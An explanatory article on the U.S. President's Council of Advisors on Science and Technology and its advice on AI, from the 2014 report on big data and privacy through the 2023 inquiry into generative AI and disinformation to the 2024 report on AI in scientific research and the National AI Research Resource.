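# The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) and its advice on artificial intelligence

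## What is PCAST, and what had it said about AI before 2021?

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a panel that advises the U.S. President on science and technology. Most of its members are professors, research managers or company executives from outside the federal government. The President appoints them, and they serve without pay. The council only makes recommendations and has no power to adopt policy or control research budgets. Each administration sets up the council again by executive order, so its size, leadership and interests change from one president to the next.

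PCAST took up artificial intelligence (AI) gradually and published no report solely on the subject before 2021. Its earlier advice on AI appeared in reports about privacy, federal computing research and industrial competitiveness, often under older labels such as "data analytics" or "machine learning".

Two other White House bodies are easy to confuse with PCAST. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is a permanent staff office, which Congress created in 1976 and whose director needs Senate confirmation. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which President Clinton set up in 1993, consists of officials from federal departments and agencies and coordinates science policy among them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023), OSTP staff support both councils, OSTP's director co-chairs PCAST, and the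 Department of Energy funds PCAST. The same person can therefore speak either as a presidential aide or as co-chair of an independent panel. A PCAST report gives the view of outside experts, while an NSTC report is the work of government officials.

Presidents have had outside panels of science advisers, with interruptions, since Franklin Roosevelt set up a Science Advisory Board in 1933. Harry Truman set up a Science Advisory Committee in 1951. Dwight Eisenhower moved it into the White House in November 1957, just after the Soviet Union launched the first Sputniks, and it became the President's Science Advisory Committee. Richard Nixon abolished it in 1973, frustrated by what he saw as its lack of support for his agenda; one member had spoken publicly against the supersonic airliner that his administration backed. Congress responded in 1976 with the law that created OSTP, but each president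 could still decide whether to have an outside panel. Ronald Reagan's science adviser had a smaller council that reported to him and not to the President. George H. W. Bush created PCAST in 1990, and Bill Clinton (1993), George W. Bush (2001), Barack Obama (2010), Donald Trump (2019), Joe Biden (2021) and Trump again (2025) each issued his own order establishing it.

### How a piece of advice reaches the President

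The council's subjects come from several sources. Its current charter, Executive Order 14177 (*President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, Federal Register, 2025), requires members to respond to requests from the President or the co-chairs. Statutes also give the council continuing duties, such as periodically reviewing federal computing research. Members can also choose subjects themselves under the council's broad general mandate. Because the co-chairs include White House aides, even these subjects may have originated in the White House.

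On January 17, 2014, President Obama announced a review of big data and privacy under his counselor John Podesta. ("Big data" was then the term for very large and varied data sets, and for the software that finds patterns in them.) Obama and Podesta asked PCAST to study the technical side. The statement of work, reprinted in PCAST's *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), limited the study to what the technology could do and might soon do.

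Nine of the council's roughly twenty members formed a working group, led by Susan Graham, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and William Press of the University of Texas. Its members included Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, Craig Mundie of Microsoft, and John Holdren, who was both co-chair of PCAST and director of OSTP. The group reviewed the technical literature and consulted outside specialists. Staff at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, outlined where the technology was heading.

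The council approved the report on April 30, in a half-hour conference call that the Energy Department had announced in the Federal Register under the title *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2014). Members of the public could register to speak for two minutes each, with ten minutes allotted in total, or send written comments of any length. A listener's rough notes, published on E Pluribus Unum in *PCAST report on big data and privacy emphasizes value of encryption* (2014), record Graham saying that the group was "still working out" some draft recommendations, and Press adding that the experts they consulted did not necessarily agree with the conclusions. Graham and Press announced the report's release on May 1 in the White House's *PCAST Releases Report on Big Data and Privacy* (2014), which said the study took 90 days. Public comments on the call could hardly have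 changed much, since the report came out about a day after the vote. Holdren and his co-chair, the geneticist Eric Lander, sent it to Obama with a cover letter.

### What the law requires

PCAST is a federal advisory committee governed by the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, now a chapter of the U.S. Code's title on *Government Organization and Employees* (2024). Under the Act, such committees are "advisory only", and the responsible official makes the decisions. Whoever creates a committee should balance its membership across points of view and guard its judgment against undue influence from special interests or the official who appoints it. Meetings are open by default and need advance notice, but a committee may close part of one. PCAST planned to do so for May 9, 2014, according to the Federal Register's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Meeting* (2014).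 Working groups that report to the full council generally fall outside the open-meeting rule, so most of the drafting happens in private.

Within a year of receiving a public report from a presidential advisory committee such as PCAST, the President or a delegate must send Congress a statement of "either proposals for action or reasons for inaction". This duty is weak because the statement goes to Congress rather than the council, reasons for doing nothing are enough, and the section that creates the duty sets no penalty for failing to respond.

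It is not entirely clear who owes that answer for the present council. In the January 2025 charter, Trump handed his functions under the Act to the Secretary of Energy but kept the duty of reporting to Congress. In September 2025 he signed a second order, the White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), which extended PCAST and other committees. Without an extension, PCAST would expire two years after its charter. The order also assigned the President's functions under the Act to the relevant department heads, "notwithstanding" any other order, which on its face moves the reporting duty to the Energy Secretary too.

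### Who wrote which AI document

The White House published several well-known documents on AI between 2014 and 2023. Readers often credit them to the wrong body, an easy mistake because OSTP's director was involved in nearly all of them.

Three federal reports on AI published in 2016 came from bodies other than PCAST. In October, an NSTC subcommittee on machine learning and AI, formed five months earlier, produced *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed the field and made recommendations to federal agencies. A task force from several agencies drafted the companion plan for federally funded research, the NSTC's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), according to its cover letter. In December, the President's economic and policy staff produced a follow-up on jobs.

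| Document | Date | Author |
|---|---|---|
| *Big Data and Privacy: A Technological Perspective* | May 2014 | PCAST |
| *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values* | May 2014 | Podesta's White House review team |
| *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* | October 2016 | NSTC subcommittee on machine learning and AI |
| *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* | October 2016 | Task force under the NSTC subcommittee on computing research |
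| *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* | December 2016 | White House staff, including the Council of Economic Advisers and OSTP |
| *National AI R&D Strategic Plan*, first update | June 2019 | NSTC Select Committee on AI |
| *Recommendations for Strengthening American Leadership in Industries of the Future* | June 2020 | PCAST |
| *National AI R&D Strategic Plan*, second update | May 2023 | NSTC Select Committee on AI |

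So the strategic plan, probably the most durable of these documents, was the work of government officials in all three editions.

### Big data and privacy, 2014

In its 2014 study, PCAST argued mainly that limits on collecting personal data would no longer do much to protect privacy. It reasoned that a data set may look harmless when someone gathers it, but can be used to identify a person and profile their habits once it is combined with other data sets, a step the council called data fusion. Nobody can know at the time of collection what an analyst will later extract, because the algorithm may not exist yet. Sensors such as security cameras add to the difficulty because they record far more than their owners need, often for sound engineering reasons.

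PCAST doubted the usual safeguards for the same reason. Anonymization gets weaker as more data becomes available, since every additional data set offers another way to match a record to a name. Deletion is unreliable when copies exist on many machines. PCAST was scathing about asking users to consent to privacy notices: "Only in some fantasy world do users actually read these notices". It wanted to put the burden on the companies that use the data. A consumer might choose a privacy profile from a trusted third party, such as a consumer organization or an app store, which would then vet apps against it.

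The council made five recommendations. The first was that policy should focus on the uses of data, meaning events in which a program acts on data, or on an inference from data, in a way that can harm someone. The second was that rules should specify outcomes and leave the choice of technology open. The other three called for more privacy research, for training and career paths in privacy protection, and for the government to lead by example in what it buys.

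Much of this was about AI, though not by that name. The draft's examples, which E Pluribus Unum reproduced, included a machine-learning system that helped police in Cambridge, Massachusetts, identify burglaries committed by the same culprit, and a college's model for spotting students likely to drop out. PCAST warned that a pattern true of a group can be false of a given member, and that such errors may disproportionately affect the poor, the elderly or minorities.

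One reason to be wary of the main recommendation is that it suited companies that gather data, and executives of Google and Microsoft sat on the working group. That does not make the technical argument wrong, and the points about re-identification and data fusion can hold regardless of who benefits. Enforcement is a harder problem, because a regulator who polices uses of data has to be able to see them, and PCAST conceded that analysis may leave no trace visible from outside. It proposed combining laws that carry civil or criminal penalties with software, some of it already in use, that records where data came from and who used it. PCAST also maintained that recommending specific privacy policies was outside its charge, but telling the government to worry less about collection looks very much like a policy view.

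### The reviews of federal computing research

PCAST's most direct early advice on AI came from reviews required by law. Under the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991, federal agencies coordinate their unclassified computing research through a program now called Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD), and an outside committee must review it periodically. Presidents have assigned these reviews to PCAST. Obama's council reviewed the program in 2010, 2013 and 2015.

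In 2010 the council asked for about $1 billion more a year for such research, some of which agencies could redirect from existing funds. PCAST's announcement listed large-scale data analysis and robotics among the priorities. In the review, PCAST also urged NSF to expand basic research on automated analysis "based on modeling and machine learning".

Five years later, PCAST's *Ensuring Leadership in Federally Funded Research and Development in Information Technology* (2015) called the response to the council's data recommendation strongly positive. OSTP had announced a Big Data Initiative in March 2012, and NSF and the National Institutes of Health had opened a joint funding program. A robotics initiative across several agencies had begun in 2011. These programs are fair evidence that agencies were moving in the direction PCAST wanted, but weaker evidence that PCAST's advice was the cause,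 because the council was grading the response to its own advice and agencies had other reasons to pursue the same fields.

The 2015 review shows what well-informed people thought of neural networks on the eve of the boom. These are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, and in the preceding five years they had sharply improved speech and image recognition. Enthusiasm for applying them, the council wrote, had "outpaced understanding of the foundations" of their success. It recommended that NSF fund work on those foundations and on the systems problems of making the networks larger. It also wanted:

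- methods for measuring the error and confidence of conclusions from large data sets
- techniques for telling causes from mere correlations
- tools to make the process and results of machine learning easier for people to understand

PCAST called for research on "robust autonomy" in robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and for ways to test and verify systems whose unexpected behavior could injure or kill. It noted that the government could not say how much it was spending in this area, because its budget categories, many almost unchanged since 1995, did not capture it. PCAST also warned that academic researchers increasingly needed large data sets and computing platforms that private companies were building, while the same companies hired away faculty and prospective graduate students. It described this as "eating our seed corn". Years later, the concern about access became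 an argument for a National AI Research Resource, a shared public supply of computing power and data for researchers.

Only three of the seven members of the working group behind this review sat on PCAST. The other four included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bill Dally of Nvidia, both of whom Biden later appointed to the council. PCAST noted that the outside members helped with the first draft but did not necessarily endorse the final version.

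### Industries of the Future, 2019 to 2021

Trump signed the next council's charter on October 22, 2019, 33 months after Obama's PCAST had held its last meeting. This was the longest gap up to then, and during it the first Trump administration began updating the AI research plan without such a council to consult. Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist and the director of OSTP, was the new council's only chair.

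Its main project was on "Industries of the Future", the administration's phrase for AI, quantum information science, advanced manufacturing, advanced communications and biotechnology. Darío Gil, the director of IBM Research, led the subcommittee that dealt with AI. Government officials also helped to shape the advice. According to the minutes of the June 30 meeting (PCAST, 2020), Gil thanked Lynne Parker, an OSTP expert, and leaders from NSF, the Energy Department and other agencies for their contributions.

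The members unanimously approved 21 recommendations, according to *PCAST Issues Recommendations to Grow Research and Workforce Opportunities*, by the lobbying firm Lewis-Burke. One was to raise federal spending on non-defense AI research from about $1 billion a year in 2020 to $10 billion by 2030, an increase of roughly 26 percent a year. *PCAST recommends bold actions*, from the State Science and Technology Institute (SSTI), a nonprofit that follows research policy, lists further AI proposals, including AI research institutes in all 50 states, national sites for testing AI systems, shared data sets, and research and training in trustworthy AI.

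A separate subcommittee under A. N. Sreeram of the chemical company Dow proposed "Industries of the Future Institutes", which would bring together several sectors and take ideas from basic research to commercial products. Each institute would work where at least two of the five industries overlap, according to *Industries of the Future Institutes* (2020), PCAST's presentation to the December 18 meeting. The PCAST (2020) agenda for that day set aside half an hour to present the plan and another half hour for discussion and a vote. The full report followed in January 2021. The administration ended within weeks, and on January 27 Biden signed the order for a new council.

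The ideas seem to have come from the White House at least as often as from PCAST, so it is debatable how much of this was advice in the ordinary sense. Droegemeier said at the June meeting that many of the recommendations were already under consideration for the 2022 budget request. The American Institute of Physics noted that the institutes resembled the "Alpha Institutes" he had suggested the year before (AIP (2020)). NSF had also begun a program of AI research institutes before PCAST asked for one in every state. A council can still be useful in this position, since endorsement by outside executives and professors may help a proposal through the budget process.

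Congress passed an Industries of the Future Act as part of the defense bill that became law on January 1, 2021. Senators had introduced it a year earlier, before PCAST reported, so the Act did not originate with the council. It directed OSTP to report to Congress on federal investment in these industries, a much smaller step than creating a network of new institutes. Under Biden, OSTP gave Congress an interim report in May 2021 and a full report the following year (OSTP, 2022).

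### Two advisory bodies that Congress created

By then PCAST was no longer the only outside panel advising on AI. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised the President and Congress on AI and defense. Its members included Horvitz and its chair, Eric Schmidt, who had served on PCAST's working groups in 2014 and 2015. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021 and closed that October.

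Congress called for the National AI Advisory Committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which was part of the same defense bill as the Industries of the Future Act. The Commerce Department set up the committee to advise the President and the White House office that coordinates federal AI programs, and its first members joined in 2022. It still exists in law, though it is unclear how active it is now. Unlike PCAST, it deals only with AI and has its own statute, so a president cannot abolish it simply by revoking an executive order.

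## How did Biden's council take up AI, and why did its question change?

Biden's council had three co-chairs. Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at Caltech, and Maria Zuber, a geophysicist at MIT, came from outside government. The third was the President's science adviser, a post three people held in turn. Eric Lander, who had also co-chaired Obama's council, resigned in February 2022 after a White House investigation found that he had mistreated staff. Biden then split Lander's duties between Francis Collins, the former director of the National Institutes of Health, who became acting science adviser and acting co-chair, and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who ran OSTP. Arati Prabhakar, an engineer who had led the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, took over from both that autumn.

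Biden amended the council's charter in September 2021 to allow up to 32 members, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that followed the council's work. Several members had first-hand knowledge of AI, including Eric Horvitz, Bill Dally and William Press, who had all worked on the council's earlier studies.

AI was a side issue in two of the council's reports. In its 2022 report on semiconductor research, the council discussed AI mainly as a reason more efficient chips were needed and as a tool for designing them. Its 2024 report on cyber-physical resilience was about keeping systems such as power grids and water supplies running when their computers fail or are attacked. In that report, the council described AI as useful to both attackers and defenders.

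The council turned to AI itself in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On April 4 it met Biden privately to discuss the technology's opportunities and risks, as Ambrose reported in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (2023). In his public remarks beforehand, which CAIDP reproduced, Biden said that technology companies had a responsibility to "make sure their products are safe before making them public". The council began its own inquiry with a different concern.

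### Five questions about deception

On May 13 the council announced a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images or other outputs after training on large data sets. The group had nine members, four of them from companies that sold AI systems or the chips to run them.

| Member | Post in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Laura Greene (co-lead) | Chief scientist, National High Magnetic Field Laboratory |
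| Terence Tao (co-lead) | Professor of mathematics, UCLA |
| Bill Dally | Chief scientist, Nvidia |
| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft |
| Jon Levin | Dean, Stanford Graduate School of Business |
| Saul Perlmutter | Physicist and director of the Berkeley Institute for Data Science |
| William Press | Professor, University of Texas |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive, AMD |
| Phil Venables | Chief information security officer, Google Cloud |

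In its invitation to the public, PCAST gave the group a broad purpose, which was to assess the opportunities and risks of generative AI and advise on how to develop it equitably, responsibly and safely. But all five questions that it especially wanted people to answer were about disinformation, authenticity and manipulation:

- how to give people reliable access to trustworthy information, and confirm that a piece of media comes from its claimed source
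- how to deal with malicious actors who use AI to manipulate what citizens believe
- what technologies, policies and infrastructure could detect and counter AI-generated disinformation
- how to keep AI-generated noise from drowning out the public's contact with elected representatives
- how to help everyone, including political and scientific leaders, learn to spot AI-generated misinformation and impersonation

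None of these questions directly addresses what a developer should have to do before releasing a model, although the one about policies leaves room for such an answer. The council meant disinformation as a start, since it said it might seek further comments later. It also pointed people with other concerns to three requests for comment already open elsewhere in the government, two from OSTP and one from a Commerce Department agency studying AI accountability.

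OSTP was doing its own work on AI alongside the council. In October 2022, under Nelson, it published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles on matters such as safe systems, discrimination and data privacy. OSTP (2023) then invited comments by July 7 for a planned national AI strategy, on a much wider range of subjects that included the standards and regulations needed to protect people's rights and safety.

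### The hearing of May 19

The council heard from six experts in San Diego six days after announcing the group. All nine members of the group attended, according to the minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023). The minutes summarize the talks but not the discussion that followed.

Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and Nvidia, was one of three speakers who dealt with science. She said her team had trained a language model on genomes instead of sentences, starting with all the known viral and bacterial genomes and then adding the Covid variants from the first year of the pandemic. The model predicted variants that appeared later, including delta and omicron. She also described "neural operators", which learn to imitate computationally intensive physical simulations and can predict at a finer resolution than the data they trained on.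 Her team used them to produce medium-term weather forecasts about 45,000 times faster than current models, and to simulate the underground storage of carbon dioxide about 700,000 times faster. They also designed a catheter that cut bacterial contamination roughly a hundredfold. A faster forecast is not necessarily a better one, and Nvidia sells the processors on which such models run.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had the stronger case. His systems learn a model of a problem and use it to guide a search through possibilities far too numerous to check one by one, such as the roughly 10¹⁷⁰ positions in Go. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts in seconds protein shapes that can take years to determine in a laboratory. The company had made its predictions for some 200 million proteins freely available, and scientists had cited the AlphaFold paper more than 10,000 times in 18 months, which is good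 evidence that people with no stake in the company were using it.

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford said that language models had raised the productivity of contact-center workers by 14 percent on average, with the least skilled gaining most. She also warned, much as PCAST had in 2015, that industry increasingly dominated AI research and hiring. She called for a national research effort that would bring in universities and government.

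The other three speakers discussed AI's effects on society. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave examples of benefit and harm. ChatGPT could help a job applicant from a disadvantaged background who did not know what a good cover letter looked like. It had also generated a false sexual harassment scandal about a law professor. He wanted research on how to evaluate generative models, which lack the ready-made measures available for systems trained to predict a known answer.

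Daron Acemoglu of MIT was more pessimistic. He argued that automation since about 1980 had held down the wages of less educated workers by taking over their tasks without creating new ones, and that AI might do the same. He also feared that a model's mistakes and biases would spread through articles and social media posts and then enter the training data of later models. Acemoglu favored models that people could question, with accurate sources and reliability scores attached to their answers. He thought it would take "a significant regulatory shock" to get the industry to build them.

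Only Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, spoke mainly about the subject of the five questions. In her experiments, most people could not tell machine-written text from human text. Her team had also used an earlier version of ChatGPT to write letters about guns, health and schools, modeled on letters by students, and sent them to members of Congress and 7,200 state legislators. Few legislators replied. She worried that such letters could create a false impression of public support, and recalled that only 6 percent of the comments the Federal Communications Commission received on net neutrality were unique. Those comments came years before ChatGPT, which suggests that generative AI makes an existing problem easier to cause and harder to detect.

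As far as the minutes show, nobody talked about AI systems escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. Hassabis said that ethics and safety had been central to DeepMind since 2010, but did not elaborate. Eleven days later he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### What the public sent in

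The council asked for comments of no more than five pages by August 1. Its compilation of comments from individuals (PCAST, 2023) has eleven entries, and the best of them cast doubt on easy answers.

Researchers at Leidos, a defense contractor, warned against relying on software that detects machine-written text. They wrote that current detectors scored between 0.79 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, with lower scores on text from newer and larger models. Better models, they added, might defeat detection entirely. David Broniatowski of George Washington University and Valerie Reyna of Cornell questioned whether bad information would crowd out good. Broniatowski's research had found that social media posts about Covid were more likely to draw on trustworthy sources than posts on other health topics. They thought the bigger danger was that people would be unable to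 find good information among so much else.

Francesca Tripodi of the University of North Carolina and Justin Reich of MIT had more confidence in teaching. Their team had tested 822 people before and after a 90-second video on checking claims online, and scores improved significantly. A test taken right after a video is weak evidence of habits a year later, but they also cited classroom trials in several countries.

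The clearest submission on safety came from Eoghan Stafford of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, writing in his own name. Answering the council's question about malicious actors, he argued that authoritarian governments could use advanced models to produce propaganda tailored to each reader, run convincing fake accounts and write spyware. Because such models often have abilities their designers did not anticipate, somebody has to test them before release. Stafford asked the government to fund research on dangerous capabilities, set standards for outside auditors, and ultimately require companies to submit their most advanced models to independent audits before deployment. People worried about catastrophic risk were asking for similar measures at the time, though his examples were about repression.

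Organizations wrote separately. Public Citizen (2023), a consumer advocacy group, warned of "very serious threats to democratic integrity", and Accountable Tech (2023), which campaigns for changes to online platforms, also wrote mainly about disinformation and manipulation. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, submitted joint comments with the Anti-Defamation League. The Computing Community Consortium, which represents academic computer scientists, stressed that university research could help reduce the risks.

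It is hard to tell whether any of this influenced the council. The day after the announcement, CAIDP had written to it that "a call for public comment should not be treated lightly". Susan Aaronson of George Washington University and two colleagues gave a reason for this concern in their submission. Of 43 national AI strategies that Aaronson had studied, only 18 involved any attempt to engage citizens directly, and only four governments, not including the United States, showed that public comments had helped shape the final text. The council told contributors that it could not promise to reply to everyone. Its compilation also includes one paper twice and attaches Stafford's covering note to another contributor's survey of attitudes to ChatGPT in schools, errors which suggest that at least whoever assembled it was not paying close attention.

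### The September briefing and the new assignment

The council met Biden again on September 27, at a hotel in San Francisco. In *Pool Reports of September 27, 2023*, the USA Today reporter Collins (2023) listed 14 participants besides the President, including Greene, Tao and three others from the working group. Staff escorted the press out before the discussion began, so there is no public account of what, if anything, the participants told Biden about disinformation.

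In his opening remarks, Biden said, "As we just heard, AI has the potential to transform research," and promised executive action on AI that fall (*Remarks by President Biden Before Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors*, 2023). The council presented policy recommendations that day on extreme weather, the public health workforce, patient safety, and research and development, according to KTVU's *Biden pledges action on patient health, AI initiatives during Bay Area visit*. The working group does not seem to have had its own recommendations ready four months after the hearing.

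Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the 2023 AI order, on October 30. It gave PCAST a single assignment, to report within 180 days on what AI could do for research on major societal and global challenges. The council was to cover obstacles to using AI in research and the practices needed to use it responsibly. Biden gave most of the other large questions to government bodies:

| Subject | Who had to deal with it |
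|---|---|
| Guidelines for testing the safety and security of AI models | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department |
| Reports from developers of the most powerful models | Commerce Department |
| Misuse of AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Department of Homeland Security, consulting the Energy Department and OSTP |
| Effects on jobs and workers | Council of Economic Advisers and Labor Department |
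| Labeling, authenticating and detecting AI-generated content | Commerce Department |

So the Commerce Department was now responsible for much of what the working group had been asking about, and in April 2024 NIST published a draft report on the technical side. The order seems to have left no one clearly responsible for protecting elected representatives from floods of fake letters or teaching people to recognize manipulation.

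The change was also less abrupt than it seems from comparing the five questions with the order. Half of the May hearing had been about science, under the title "AI Enabling Science", and research was the use of AI that Biden singled out in September. Prabhakar was both the council's co-chair and Biden's science adviser, so the council may well have had a say in its new assignment, which would have suited a group led by a physicist and a mathematician. But that is a guess, and the White House could equally have decided that an outside panel should not handle a subject as politically sensitive as disinformation.

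The council appears never to have published a recommendation on disinformation. The Biden White House archive's list of PCAST blog posts includes three from after the May 2023 invitation, which are about nutrition and groundwater. The list is weak evidence by itself because it omits the council's 2024 reports, but those reports were on other subjects. Any advice that members gave Biden privately has not been made public.

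### Did the council neglect safety?

The council can fairly be criticized for never independently assessing whether the most advanced models might be dangerous in themselves, or what their developers should have to show before releasing them. In 2023 its members included senior scientists from Microsoft and Nvidia and some of the country's best-known researchers, yet it asked the public about fake news and then studied how AI could help scientists.

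The obvious reply is that others had that job. By September 2023, as Biden told the council, 15 companies had begun to carry out voluntary commitments that included independent safety testing. The order then put agencies with staff and legal powers in charge of testing, reporting and weapons risks. There was even another outside panel with a better claim to the subject. Congress had included "progress toward artificial general intelligence" among the topics for the National AI Advisory Committee, according to the Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023). (The term means AI that can match or outperform people across an extremely wide range of tasks.)

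This reply is mostly convincing for the period after October 2023, when PCAST had six months to finish a report on something else. It is less convincing for the spring, when the council was choosing its own questions and could have included one about dangerous capabilities. The order also did not forbid the council from returning to the subject later. The agencies could write guidelines and collect test results, but they answered to the President, and an outside council is supposed to be able to tell him when his agencies' plans are inadequate.

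## What did the 2024 report on AI in research recommend, and what came of it?

Biden's assignment led to PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024), a report of about 60 pages on what AI could do for science. The working group that had asked the public about disinformation also wrote this report, with one new member, John Banovetz of 3M. The report left out national security, jobs and the authenticity of media because the 2023 AI order had given those subjects to other bodies.

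The group had evidently done some work on its first question, though. In the slides for the vote, PCAST listed the people it had consulted, including Hany Farid of Berkeley, who specializes in detecting faked images, and Andy Parsons, who led Adobe's work on tracing where media comes from. None of the recommendations deals with either subject.

### Why AI might speed up science

The council began by considering four ways of doing science: experiment, theory, computer simulation and the search for patterns in large data sets. Experiments and clinical trials are slow and expensive. Theorists face more possible explanations than anyone can examine. Simulations can be inaccurate or need enormous computing power, and data sets are often incomplete, biased or noisy.

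AI learns from data, so it helps with large data sets. The council also made the more ambitious claim that AI could reduce the other obstacles. A model trained on past results can rank untested candidates, so that a laboratory makes only the most promising ones. A model trained on the output of a slow simulation can approximate its results in seconds. These methods work best where someone can check the results. A model that ranks candidate drugs can be wrong most of the time and still save money if a laboratory tests the drugs before anyone relies on them.

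The council's first example was materials science. Nobody knows how to design a superconductor, a material that carries electricity with almost no loss, and researchers have found the existing ones largely by trial and error. PCAST cited work in which teams at private companies used AI to propose millions of new materials, nearly half a million of which looked stable enough that a laboratory might be able to grow them. In the slides, this became millions of "new stable materials that can be automatically synthesized in a laboratory", which is a much bigger claim.

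The evidence on weather was better, because forecasters can compare a prediction with what happened. One AI model could forecast a week of global weather in seconds, with accuracy comparable to conventional models. But its resolution was coarser, at 31 km compared with about 13 km for the U.S. National Weather Service's global model, and it needed a conventional model to supply its starting conditions. The council predicted that being "caught unprepared and off guard by extreme weather events" would become a thing of the past. That prediction went far beyond this evidence, and good forecasts don't help people who never receive them or cannot leave.

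The council reported that chip engineers can spend about 80 person-months adapting a library of standard circuit components to a new manufacturing process, and that an AI tool had cut this effort by a factor of more than a thousand. Nvidia developed that tool and several others in the same chapter. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, was in the working group, so some of the council's evidence came from a member's employer.

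### The five recommendations

| What the council found | What it recommended |
|---|---|
| Many researchers cannot get access to advanced models | Share computing power, data and models widely, above all by fully funding the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) |
| Advanced research needs high-quality data | Give approved researchers more secure access to federal data sets |
| AI suits joint work by universities, companies and government | Support basic and applied research that brings them together |
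| Without proper tests and good practice, AI can give unreliable results that harm a field | Adopt principles of responsible use at every stage of research |
| AI and human expertise work best together | Encourage new ways of using AI assistance in scientific work |

Alongside its first finding, the council warned of an "AI monoculture", in which applications depend on very few providers or model designs. It was as concerned about science as about the economy, because research advances when people approach a problem in different ways. If everyone uses the same few models, they may all miss the same better answer. Proprietary models also make it hard for other scientists to repeat a result. NAIRR was supposed to help by giving universities the means to build and study their own models, including smaller ones that need less computing power.

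The council argued that the government holds a great deal of data that science could use. For example, declassified military satellite images could improve wildfire prediction, and anonymized health records could show which safety measures protect patients. Much of this data is sensitive, so the council wanted to expand existing pilot programs that let approved researchers work with it under controls. It also favored technical protections, such as adding random noise to results to keep individuals from being identified, though it conceded that no technique gives complete privacy.

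The fourth recommendation came closest to proposing a new rule. It asked agencies to "consider" requiring researchers who use AI to give their funder a plan that assesses risks such as bias, leaks of sensitive information, irreproducible results and harmful applications. The plan would also describe how people would supervise any automated process. The council compared this to the data management plans that funders already require, and wanted agencies to supply sample answers to limit the paperwork. In the slides, the wording had been that agencies "should require" such plans.

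The council was firmer about automation, writing that the aim "should not be to maximize the amount of automation" but to let people do good science with AI's help. It argued first that the AI of 2024 was too unreliable to work unsupervised and weak at creativity and strategy, and second that human scientists should go on directing research whatever the tools could do. Better models can undermine only the first reason, because the second is a judgment about what science is for.

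### The meeting of April 23

The council heard a presentation of the report, discussed it and approved it in a one-hour public video meeting. According to the published minutes, members mostly asked how to carry out the recommendations, and nobody opposed any of them.

Frances Arnold, one of the co-chairs, said that users still need to question a model and understand what it is doing. Terence Tao replied that AI should be paired with other tools. In mathematics, he said, formal verification can check whether an argument is correct, regardless of whether it came from a person or a machine. (The mathematician writes the proof in a precise computer language, and a program checks every step.) Arnold asked how that would work for materials. Laura Greene, Tao's co-lead, said that people had to be involved throughout. She added that nobody in her field believed DeepMind's discoveries would help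 identify new materials. Greene studies correlated electron materials, which include many superconductors. The electrons in these solids interact so strongly that standard calculations often fail.

So a leader of the working group doubted its first example, in the area where the council had the highest hopes. Her doubt concerned one company's predictions and one class of materials, and she was interested in a different use of AI, searching the literature based on experienced researchers' hunches. Still, the published chapter on materials does not mention her objection.

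Other members raised problems that the recommendations did not fully solve. Andrea Goldsmith of Princeton pointed out that applying for computing time is difficult, which could exclude the people NAIRR was meant to reach. Saul Perlmutter worried that AI would leave people "armed but dangerous", able to produce what looks like real analysis but answers the wrong question. William Press was less worried, and described asking a language model to write code for analyzing census data and then a second program to check the output for bias. This check is useful but weak, because a model that fails to recognize a bias is unlikely to test for it.

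Dally said it was critical to authorize and fund NAIRR immediately, and warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI by investing too little. Nvidia would probably have sold many of the program's processors, though university researchers also wanted the program. The council then voted unanimously to accept the report. According to the minutes, the only public comment came after the vote and lasted two minutes.

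### What NAIRR was supposed to be

The idea was several years old by then. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF to set up the NAIRR Task Force in consultation with OSTP. Its 12 members came in equal numbers from universities, government and private organizations. They published their plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023.

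The plan called for an independent operator to run a single website through which researchers could reach computers, data and software from many suppliers, including existing supercomputers and commercial cloud services. There would be one zone for open research and a more secure one for sensitive data. At first, 50,000 researchers and students could each have 1,000 hours on a machine with four graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. Capacity would triple by about the end of the second year.

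The NAIRR Task Force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, an average of about $433 million a year. Most of that, $2.25 billion, was for computing, data and other resources, in installments of $750 million every two years to keep the equipment up to date. The operator would need another $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation $5 million. PCAST reported the task force's estimate as "on the order of $500 million per year over six years". That is acceptable as a round number, but it adds up to $3 billion, $400 million more than the task force asked for.

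The task force also suggested a pilot using existing facilities, to run until the full resource was ready. NSF launched one on January 24, 2024, three months before the council reported. It had no dedicated funds at the time, and Tao described it at the April meeting as a small program that used donated resources. Its partners included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). This made the pilot a doubtful remedy for a monoculture, since it relied partly on the kind of large provider the council did not want science to depend on.

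### NAIRR since 2024

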